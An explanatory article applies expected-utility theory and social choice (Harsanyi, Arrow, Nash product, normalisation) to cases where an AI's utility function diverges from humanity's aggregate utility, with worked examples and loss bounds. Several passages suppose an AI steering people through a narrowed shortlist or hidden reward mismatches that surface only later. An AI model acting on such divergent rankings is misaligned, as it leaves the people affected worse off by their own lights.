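# When an AI's Utility Function Diverges from Humanity's in Shared Decisions

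## What does it mean for an AI and humanity to rank outcomes differently?

An AI that takes part in a decision affecting many people may rank the options differently from those people. Decision theorists describe a ranking with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The AI has one utility function, and humanity is usually idealised as having another, its aggregate utility, which combines the utilities of everyone the decision affects. A difference between the two rankings is called a divergence, and it can lead the AI to pick, or steer people towards, an option that people as a whole rate below another they could have had. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists negotiation, lending and household saving among the decisions in which people already rely on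 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### An imaginary town with three options

Suppose a town has money for one health project, and an AI helps choose it. The residents live in three districts of equal size. The town can replace its old water pipes, which would help everyone somewhat. It can build a hospital wing in the north, which northerners would value highly but southerners would hardly value at all because they live an hour's drive away. Or it can pay for a new screening programme that has a 50% chance of working very well and would otherwise achieve nothing. The utilities below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

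| | North | Centre | South | Town's total | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Hospital wing | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 70 |
| Screening, if it works | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 100 |
| Screening, if it fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screening, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 50 |

The pipes rank first on the town's total, followed by the hospital wing and then the screening programme. The AI puts the hospital wing first, then screening, then the pipes. Its developers may have trained it to raise the number of patients treated, and clean water mostly helps by keeping people from needing treatment, so the AI could choose this order without being hostile or stupid.

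An AI that aims only at human wellbeing could still rank outcomes differently from the people it affects. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic study of existential risk from AI, compares an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's wellbeing with one that maximises the average. The two disagree about how many people there should be. The study argues that whichever formula such an AI follows, its parameters will differ from those of some individuals and may be far from the population's average.

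### From preferences to numbers

An outcome is one way things could turn out. A preference is a comparison in which the agent ranks one option above another or is indifferent between them. Some options, like the pipes, lead to a single outcome for certain. The screening programme is a lottery, an option with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, which for the AI is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

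It is not obvious that an agent should judge lotteries this way, or that a single set of numbers could capture its preferences. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly when such a set can. Their theorem rests on four axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the axioms and the disputes about each.

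The first is completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It is questionable whether anyone must be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The second is transitivity: if the hospital wing is at least as good as screening, and screening is at least as good as the pipes, then the hospital wing is at least as good as the pipes. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. An agent with circular preferences will trade round the circle, pay for one of the trades, and end up with what it started with, minus the payment.

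The third axiom, continuity, requires that for any bad, middling and good outcomes, there is some probability at which the agent is indifferent between getting the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the bad and the good. This applies even when the bad outcome is death. People will cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small chance of dying, although many of them insist that no such chance is worth ten dollars.

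The fourth axiom, independence, has caused the most trouble. If an agent prefers A to B, it must also prefer a lottery that yields A with some probability, and otherwise C, to the same lottery with B in A's place. C is common to both lotteries, so it should not affect the choice. The French economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which it does. Suppose people can have $2,400 for certain, or a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. But when they choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, many prefer the second. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), while the second implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both.

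Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome in between and some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. (The AI's 70 for the hospital wing, on a scale of 0 to 100, means that it is indifferent between the wing for certain and a 70% chance of a screening programme that works.) Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and the worst. The chance of the best in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility,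 and the agent prefers whichever option makes that chance larger.

The theorem does not determine which outcomes get high numbers. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility* illustrates this with a choice between saving one life for certain and saving a thousand with a probability of 1%. Maximising expected utility requires a chooser to be consistent across such cases, but it does not determine what is "worth it". Coherence concerns how preferences fit together, so an agent can be coherent and still have preferences that people would find appalling. The AI in the town can satisfy all four axioms while ranking the pipes last, and so could an AI that ranked a failed screening programme above everything else.

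### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and both represent the same preferences. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation. It leaves every preference unchanged, much as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is.

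Changes that preserve only the order of the certain outcomes can still alter how the AI ranks risky options. If the AI's utility for a successful screening programme rises from 100 to 200 and its other utilities stay the same, that order doesn't change, but the expected utility of screening doubles to 100 and overtakes that of the hospital wing. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore affect the AI's choices, but the zero point and the unit do not.

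We therefore can't conclude from the AI's 70 and the town's 15 for the hospital wing that the AI wants it more. Divergence means ranking options differently, so an AI whose function equalled five times the town's total plus a hundred would not diverge from the town. Its numbers would look strange, but it would rank every option, including lotteries, as the town does.

The same freedom causes a problem when adding up different people's utilities. Tripling every northerner's numbers describes the northerners' preferences just as well as before, but it changes the totals to 30 for the pipes and 35 for the hospital wing, reversing the town's ranking even though no resident has changed their mind. Adding utilities therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of how much one person's gain counts against another person's loss, which individual preferences alone don't provide.

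### Aggregate utility and loss by human lights

As a first approximation, then, humanity's aggregate utility is a weighted sum. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the utility functions of the people affected and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights, the aggregate utility of an option *x* is

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

with expected utilities in place of plain ones where *x* is a lottery. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, use a sum of this kind to judge algorithms that serve many different users, and weight each type of user by its share of the population. The table gives each district a weight of one.

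Measured by human utilities, the loss from a choice is the aggregate utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen. If the AI gets its way in the town, the loss is 18 − 15 = 3. With weights of one third, as in Song and colleagues' scheme, the loss would be 1, so the figure means little on its own. Under either set of weights, choosing the hospital wing loses two thirds of the difference in aggregate utility between the town's best and worst options.

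By this definition, the loss depends on what was knowable before the choice. Suppose the town picks screening and screening works. The residents end up at 27, better off than the pipes would have made them, but the choice still carried a loss of 4.5 because it was a poor bet by their own reckoning. Not every divergence produces a loss. An AI that ranked the pipes first, screening second and the hospital wing third would disagree with the town about the last two places but still choose the pipes. Its disagreement would cause no loss as long as the pipes remained an option.

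### Three ways to share a decision

How a divergence causes a loss depends on the roles the AI and people play in the decision. In the simplest arrangement, the AI decides on people's behalf. Buchanan and Foster point out that someone who delegates a decision cannot specify a preference for every case in advance, so the AI uses its own ranking for the rest. They asked twelve language models to choose between financial assets that differed in return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so a client offered the same assets would end up with a different portfolio depending on which company's model chose.

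In the second arrangement, the AI advises and people decide. Song and colleagues study the common case in which an algorithm narrows a long list of options to a short one, from which a person picks. This is often safer, but the result still depends on what the algorithm puts on the shortlist. If the town's AI presents only the hospital wing and the screening programme, the residents will compare the two carefully, correctly prefer the hospital wing, and lose exactly what they would have lost if the AI had decided alone.

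The line between deciding and advising is blurry in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a scale of five levels. At the highest level, the user only observes, with access to activity logs and an emergency off switch. One level down, the user approves consequential actions, and the framework lists "meaningless approvals" as a problem that designers have yet to solve. A town council that approves whatever the AI proposes has handed over the decision, even if the council still formally makes it.

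Bargaining is the third arrangement, and the least familiar. It arises when each party can make the other better or worse off. Imagine that the AI runs the town's ambulances and the town supplies the AI's electricity. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models humans and AI in this way and stresses that nobody has to sit down and negotiate; it is enough that what one party does affects the other. The result then depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if bargaining fails. Failure need not mean a fight, only that the two stop cooperating. A town that understands its own interests perfectly, and sees all three options, might still accept the hospital wing because the alternative is no ambulances. (If the AI is a mere tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party.)

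### What an AI's utility function describes

An AI can rank outcomes without wanting anything in the sense that a person does. Mohseni treats the preferences of a population, human or artificial, as a summary of what its members reliably do, and makes no claim about their inner states. Economists call this the revealed-preference reading. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, and for some purposes they may be right. The revealed-preference reading is enough for shared decisions, because the residents get the hospital wing whether or not the AI has anything like a desire for it.

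In the online discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one commenter objects that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function. This is trivially true, since even a stopped clock maximises the function that gives 1 to standing still and 0 to everything else. The thin reading is useful only if somebody first fixes the list of outcomes, then fits utilities to some of the agent's choices and uses them to predict the others. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, fitting utilities to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes.

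A utility function that accurately predicts which of two outcomes a model picks may reveal very little about how hard the model works towards either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted such functions for seven models and predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. Blind judges, themselves language models, preferred the piece written for a high-ranked outcome over one written for a low-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, since the pieces they wrote when simply urged to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons.

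Real people and machines also fit the theory only roughly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the four axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often, though not always. An AI that tries to serve a person's utility function instead of its own may also judge that person's preferences inconsistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers.

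On the human side, Allais's choices are one example among many. *A quantum probabilistic framework for reasoning coherence under contextual variability* reviews evidence that people's preferences shift when someone adds an irrelevant option or changes the order of presentation, even with real rewards at stake. Buchanan and Foster found a similar effect in their models, where adding a third, plainly worse asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference mostly held, and the model's actual choices changed only where it was close to indifferent. That is somewhat reassuring, but the residents may care a great deal about the outcome when the AI is nearly indifferent, and then a change in how the options are presented can leave them much worse off.

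## Can humanity's preferences be combined into one utility function?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts three assumptions has to combine the residents' utilities in a weighted sum, rather than multiplying them or looking only at the worst-off district. The first two assumptions are that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that the group's ranking does too. The third is the Pareto principle. If option A is at least as good as option B for everyone, the group must rank A at least as high, and if A is also better for someone, the group must rank it higher. The proof requires this principle to cover lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes.

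### Why the assumptions lead to a sum

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result using two people and four kinds of fruit. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries, but both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each person's utility is 0 for a coconut and 1 for a banana. The group's utility is 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. Ann's utility for an apple is *a* and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The problem is to find *x*, the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

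Suppose first that Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *a* and otherwise a coconut. Since Bob is unaffected, the group is also indifferent, by the Pareto principle. If the group's utility is *w* when Ann has a banana and Bob a coconut, then it is *a* × *w* when Ann has an apple instead. Similarly, if the group's utility is *v* when Bob has the banana and Ann a coconut, then it is *s* × *v* when Bob has a strawberry instead.

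We can now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both people the fruit they like and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of their fruit in either toss, so neither cares which toss takes place, and the group must be indifferent too. The first toss has a group utility of ½*x* and the second ½*aw* + ½*sv*. These must be equal, so *x* = *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum.

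Someone who cares about equality should object to the step involving the coin tosses. The first toss always leaves Ann and Bob equally lucky, while the second always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries.

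Other critics deny that a group's ranking should satisfy the axioms. A commenter on the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* imagines two agents, one who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one who wants to turn it into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither worse off than the fight would have to prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to either outcome for certain. No expected utility maximiser can have that preference, because the expected utility of a lottery never exceeds the utility of its best outcome.

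The post stresses that if an AI maximises the expected value of something other than a weighted sum of people's utilities, it will go against everyone's wishes in some possible choice, as long as people agree about at least one pair of options. The town's AI already does this. It ranks the screening programme above the pipes, although every district prefers the pipes, at 6, to screening, at 4.5 on average. No set of positive weights could produce that ranking. Smaller departures from a weighted sum do less damage. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a group function that violates unanimity only slightly is still close to a weighted sum.

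### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. An AI that gave one resident a weight of a million and everyone else a weight of one would satisfy all three assumptions. According to *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the sizes of people's utilities already mean something. The theorem also doesn't settle whose utilities belong in the sum, such as whether to include those of future people or AIs, and it assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

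When preferences are combined, the result can depend heavily on the weight each person's preferences get. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe might have to choose between a park and a library.

| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 17 | 16 |
| Total with Ben's utilities doubled | 21 | 22 |

The park has the higher total by one point. Doubling Ben's utilities changes none of his preferences, but it makes the library win by one point. Adding 100 to both of Ben's original numbers would raise both totals by 100 and leave the park ahead. Adding people's utilities therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero.

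Harsanyi drew this distinction himself in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). Utilitarians must compare the sizes of people's gains and losses, whereas the philosopher John Rawls's rule of favouring the worst-off requires comparing how well off people are. Harsanyi thought that people compare gains all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert considers which friend would enjoy it most. Such judgements can be meaningful even when they are mistaken, and Harsanyi accepted that they often are, especially across cultures. For example, he might never find out whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

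Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit for comparing people's utility. In principle, that unit would determine how to weight each person's utility, but nobody can measure it for billions of people.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities derived from choices between lotteries might not measure how well off people are. If they don't, Harsanyi had not shown that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". On that view, "wellbeing" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory, and Harsanyi was entitled to give it one.

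### Can rankings do the job alone?

A few years before Harsanyi's theorem, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that we can't, in general, avoid these comparisons by asking people only to rank the options. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimity, no single person may dictate the result, and the group's choice from a set of options must depend only on how people rank those options (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

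Majority voting illustrates the problem. Suppose the town adds a swimming pool to the list. Ana ranks the park first, then the pool, then the library. Ben's order is library, park, pool, and Chloe's is pool, library, park. Two of the three prefer the library to the park, two prefer the park to the pool, and two prefer the pool to the library, so the group's ranking is circular.

Peitler and Schlag explain that knowing each person's attitude to lotteries doesn't remove the impossibility if the rule still has to ignore everything outside the current options. They give an example from the economist David Pearce. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under option *x* and 1,000 each under option *y*. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which *y* would cure. Four of the five children prefer *x*, and the rankings of *x* and *y* don't show that *x* is monstrous. To see that, a planner has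 to know how each child compares losing one toy with something else, such as their own death.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Peitler and Schlag build this context into the rule by rescaling each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adding them with equal weights. They prove that this is the only rule that meets versions of Arrow's other requirements and treats people equally, once either of two conditions is relaxed in a particular way. If the independence of irrelevant alternatives is relaxed, 0 and 1 are each person's worst and best of all possible outcomes. Arrow also assumed, without stating it as an axiom, that removing an option never changes how the group ranks the rest. If that condition is relaxed instead, 0 and 1 are each person's worst and best of the options currently available.

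The difference changes the result in the kindergarten. If *x* and *y* are the only options that set the scale, each child's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0. This amounts to a majority vote, which *x* wins by four to one. If the scale includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, losing one toy barely lowers a child's score, so *x* scores 4 and *y* scores nearly 5. But somebody has to decide which outcomes count as possible, and for a powerful AI that list could be enormous.

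Normalising can also reverse ordinary policy decisions. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and a regulator could force it to charge everyone $30. Measured in money, consumers gain more in total from the single price ($82,500) than from separate prices ($71,250). On the 0–1 scale, with equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices score 0.50 and the single price about 0.39, because the single price takes away most of what students stood to gain.

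*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalising by variance instead, on the grounds that this comes closest to giving everyone an "equal say". Variance measures how widely numbers are spread around their average. The method divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out.

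### One person against billions

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a 2025 forum post, argues that variance normalisation would be disastrous in a powerful AI. In its example, Bob gives the maximum utility to exactly one option and the minimum to every other. Most people's utilities are less "spiky" because they see many possible worlds as close to the best and many as close to the worst. Under variance normalisation, the post concludes, Bob would outvote billions of them.

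Suppose there are *n* options and each counts equally. After normalisation, the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else is about √*n*. For someone who finds half the options excellent and the other half terrible, the gap between excellent and terrible is always 2. With a hundred options, Bob's gap is about 10, enough to outweigh five people who think his favourite is terrible. To outweigh eight billion such people, Bob needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options. There would be far more options than that if they included all the ways an AI could rearrange the world, or all the successors it could build.

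Bob's power depends on both the long list of options and variance normalisation (the post says two related methods fail in the same way). On a list of three projects, he would have little more influence than anyone else. On the 0–1 scale, he could never move the total by more than 1, however long the list. But that scale gives people who can imagine extremely good or bad outcomes very little say over everyday matters, because those outcomes set the ends of their scale. People can also gain by misreporting what they want, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to lying unless it ignores unanimity or makes someone a dictator.

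### What happens to people who want to harm others?

The post also considers people who want the AI to hurt someone. Suppose an AI always picks the option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and mildly want the other 49% to suffer, the AI will make that 49% suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that barely cares, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that risk.

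A sum does better here because it includes how much people care. If 51 people each gain 0.01 from the suffering of 49 others who each lose 1, the total falls by 48.49, and the AI leaves the minority alone. But the sum still counts pleasure in cruelty as a benefit. If 101 people each gain 0.01 from the suffering of one victim who loses 1, the total rises by 0.01, and the AI harms the victim.

Letting people negotiate can give more power to those who want to harm others, even though it might seem to protect minorities. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. In one version, a delegate bargains on behalf of each person, and all the delegates assume that chance will settle the vote if they can't agree. One post gives the example of Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves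 to suffer. The other delegates will make concessions to Bill to avoid even a small chance of the outcome he wants, and the worse the harm he wants, the more he can demand.

The post considers two repairs and rejects both. Allowing only actions that make nobody worse off would rule out every action, including doing nothing, because in a large population anything the AI does will make someone worse off. Removing chance would leave the majority unchecked again.

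A third repair is to leave malice out of the sum. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. If the AI counted only those, Bill's wish to see others suffer would carry no weight. But neither would a parent's wish for a child to flourish, and somebody would have to decide which wishes belong in which category. Still, this seems the most promising answer to the post, which concludes more broadly that any AI built to do what a group wants denies individuals meaningful influence over what it wants for them. The examples show only that some ways of combining preferences reward extreme or hateful ones.

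### Adding or multiplying

The best-known alternative to the sum is the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies people's utilities. If group *a* has a share *b*ₐ of the population and gets utility *u*ₐ(*c*) from option *c*, the two rules choose the option that maximises

sum: Σ *b*ₐ*u*ₐ(*c*)  product: Π *u*ₐ(*c*)^(*b*ₐ).

The product favours even distributions, because a very low number for anyone greatly reduces the result. It also avoids the problem with units. In the earlier example, the park scores 8 × 4 × 5 = 160 and the library 3 × 6 × 7 = 126. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles both products, so the park still wins. But adding 10 to both of Ana's utilities changes the scores to 360 and 546, and the library wins. Unlike the sum, the product doesn't need a common unit, but it does need a meaningful zero for each person. Bargaining theorists usually set that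 zero at the disagreement point.

Harsanyi's theorem is also a problem for the product when outcomes are uncertain. The screening programme gives each district 9 if it works and 0 if it fails, so the product is 729 half the time and 0 the other half. The average is 364.5, compared with 216 for the pipes. An AI that maximised the expected product would therefore choose screening, although every district prefers the pipes. It could avoid this by multiplying the districts' expected utilities instead, which gives screening only about 91. But then it would sometimes prefer a lottery to all of the lottery's possible outcomes, as with the paperclips and staples. Peitler and Schlag note that no group ranking that satisfies the expected utility axioms can produce the choices given by Nash's method.

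Many people still find the product's answers fairer. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to pick the "best compromise" from three hypothetical proposals by their local health department, which would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals would shorten waits or journeys, cut the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives. In one scenario, a proposal saved one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The uneven proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the even one has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

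The main test used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed. Three participants answered each scenario in each of four contexts, giving 216 answers per condition. When participants saw only the numbers, 116 answers matched the product, 37 matched the sum, and the rest were for the remaining proposal. Other participants also saw charts, which showed the sum as an area, the product as a volume, or both. In each of those conditions, even when the chart showed only the sum, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and at most 38 matched the sum. The product also did better than a rule that helps only the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality.

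These results are weaker evidence against adding utilities than they look. Participants saw dollars, minutes and years, and the experiment's "sum" added those quantities rather than their value to each person. If a person's first $51 of savings matters more to them than the next $50, someone who adds utilities will often prefer the even split too. Moore and colleagues note that, for certain outcomes, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, which give each extra unit less value than the one before. Asking for a "compromise" may also have nudged people towards equal shares.

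The choice of rule won't always matter. In existing datasets that Moore and colleagues recast as problems of this kind, the two rules disagreed in 0.7% to 15% of cases. GPT-4, the best of the language models they tested, also favoured the product where the rules disagreed. But when both rules gave the same answer, GPT-4 often gave a different one, so it may have chosen the product for different reasons than people did.

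### Are preferences the right standard?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a deeper objection to both the sum and the product. Both rules start from a utility function for each person, and people may not have one. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent. A utility function has to rank one above the other or make them equal, so an AI that used one could steer the person towards a life they had never judged to be better.

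Adding people's preferences together carries over any flaws in them, and even a firm preference can be a poor guide. People form preferences from their values and reasons, often on the spot, and may adapt them to oppressive conditions or addictions. The preferences they report also depend on the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but this would not settle whether the model should write them, because the question left out what users think about the law or the writers' rights.

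They conclude that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and could accept as fair. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a good assistant should help its user without harming others. This approach avoids the computation that maximising all of humanity's preferences would require, and the danger of giving one system the power to do it.

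This is a strong case against building an AI to maximise a sum of preferences, but a much weaker one against using aggregate utility to judge what an AI does. Calling an AI's choice worse for people requires some standard of better and worse, and so does judging whether a negotiated rule has served them badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves separate the procedure an AI follows from the standard by which people judge the results, and they still treat preferences as evidence of what people value.

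The standard doesn't have to rank everything, either. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies how to combine incomplete preferences, representing each person's preferences with several utility functions. One option counts as better for a person only if all of that person's functions agree, and the rest remains undecided. Similarly, an observer who is unsure of the weights can count an option as better only if it comes out ahead under every set of weights they consider possible. In the town, the pipes beat the screening programme under any positive weights, so an AI that chooses screening over the pipes has made a worse choice by any version of the sum. The case against the hospital wing depends more on the weights. If the other two districts count equally, the pipes beat the wing only if the north's utilities get less than 1.75 times the weight of each of the others.

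## When does a difference between the two functions change the choice?

An AI and humanity rank all lotteries the same way only if the AI's utility function is a positive affine transformation of humanity's. Otherwise, they rank at least one pair of lotteries in opposite orders, unless one of the functions is constant, meaning that its holder is indifferent between everything.

For example, the residents and the AI in the town from earlier agree on the best outcome, a screening programme that works, and on the worst, one that fails. If we rescale both functions so that these outcomes get 1 and 0, the hospital wing gets 15/27, or about 0.56, on the town's scale and 0.70 on the AI's. A better screening programme with a 63% chance of working would have an expected utility of 0.63 on both scales, so the town would prefer the programme and the AI would prefer the wing.

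Suppose the AI and people share a best and a worst outcome, and we rescale both utility functions so that the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If the rescaled functions give different numbers to the same outcome, we can construct a choice on which the AI and people disagree. We pick a probability between the two numbers and offer a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and otherwise the worst. Only one party will prefer the gamble to the outcome. If the rescaled functions never differ, each original function is a positive affine transformation of the other. If the AI and people have different best outcomes, or different worst ones, we don't need a gamble, because they already rank those two outcomes in opposite orders.

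An AI can't safely ignore distinctions that people care about. Suppose people give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, while the AI gives them 1, 0 and 0. The AI never ranks two certain outcomes in the opposite order from people, though it is indifferent between B and C. But if the choice is between B for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of A and a 75% chance of C, the AI prefers the gamble and people prefer B.

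If an AI ranks two options in the opposite order from people, the difference does no harm until it affects what the AI picks, as with the AI that disagreed with the town only about the last two places. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the difference can also stay hidden until then. If the AI's favourite option becomes unreachable, it may choose the outcome people like least, and nothing in its earlier behaviour would have revealed the problem.

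### Agreeing about outcomes but not about risk

Suppose a disaster threatens 2,200 people. Option B saves 1,000 of them for certain. Option C has a 50% chance of saving all 2,200 and otherwise saves nobody. An AI whose utility is the number of lives saved picks C, which saves 1,100 people on average. If humanity's utility is instead the square root of the number of lives saved, B has a utility of √1,000 ≈ 31.6 and C has an expected utility of ½ × √2,200 ≈ 23.5. Humanity would then pick B, because it values C only as much as saving about 550 lives for certain.

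Both functions rank more survivors above fewer, so asking the AI to choose between guaranteed outcomes would not reveal the divergence. The AI takes the gamble if the chance of success is above 1,000/2,200, or about 45%, and people take it if the chance is above the square root of that, about 67%. They choose differently only when the chance is between those figures, so at most odds the gamble would not reveal the divergence either.

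Whether humanity should be this cautious is debatable. If everyone under threat is equally likely to be among the 1,000, B gives each person a 45% chance of surviving and C gives 50%. If people care only about their own survival, they all prefer C, and by the Pareto principle the group must too. The square-root function makes sense only if people also care about something else, such as avoiding the loss of a whole community or, at the extreme, of humanity.

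### How much a small difference can cost

If the two functions are close, the loss by human lights has a simple upper limit. Let *W* be humanity's utility function and *V* the AI's, and suppose that after suitable scaling they never differ by more than *e* on any outcome. They can't differ by more than *e* on any lottery either, because an expected utility is an average over outcomes. If *b* is people's best available option and *a* is the AI's choice, the loss is

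*W*(*b*) − *W*(*a*) = [*W*(*b*) − *V*(*b*)] + [*V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*)] + [*V*(*a*) − *W*(*a*)].

The first and last brackets are each at most *e*. The middle one is at most zero, because the AI chose *a*. The loss is therefore at most 2*e*. In the worst case, the AI undervalues people's best option by *e* and overvalues its own choice by *e*.

"Suitable scaling" means that we may use whichever positive affine transformation of the AI's function makes *e* smallest. In the disaster example, with anything from 0 to 2,200 people saved, the best fit is about *V*(*n*) = 5.86 + 0.0213*n*, which is always within about 5.86 of √*n*. People therefore can't lose more than about 11.7 units of expected utility from the AI's choice. They lose about 8 if it chooses C over B. The loss could reach the limit if the AI had to choose between saving 550 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving 2,200.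 The AI is indifferent between these, but people value the gamble only half as highly and lose 11.7 if the AI takes it.

The hard part is knowing *e*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the error always has a limit if the scores are bounded, but that this limit may be too large to be informative. The paper instead lets the limit grow as an AI's behaviour moves away from a known baseline. It leaves measuring how fast the limit grows for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

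Engineers can more easily measure an average error on a sample. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives a limit from this for models trained with a penalty for straying from their original behaviour. If *r* is the reward used in training and *h* is the one people care about, the loss, with the penalty included, is at most

(*β*/2) × *C* × Var(*h* − *r*),

where *β* is larger the weaker the penalty. The variance measures how much the gap between the two rewards varies across the sample, so a constant gap costs nothing. *C* is a coverage factor, which is large if training favours responses that were rare in the sample. A small measured error is then little comfort, because most of the sample came from somewhere else.

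These limits also assume that the AI and people agree on the probabilities. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, whereas real agents have to work them out. An AI with exactly humanity's utility function could still choose badly if it mispredicted the consequences.

A world model is what an AI uses to predict the effects of its actions, and a policy is a rule for how to act in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer et al., 2026) proves that if two world models don't rank all policies identically, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, except in trivial cases where every policy is equally good.

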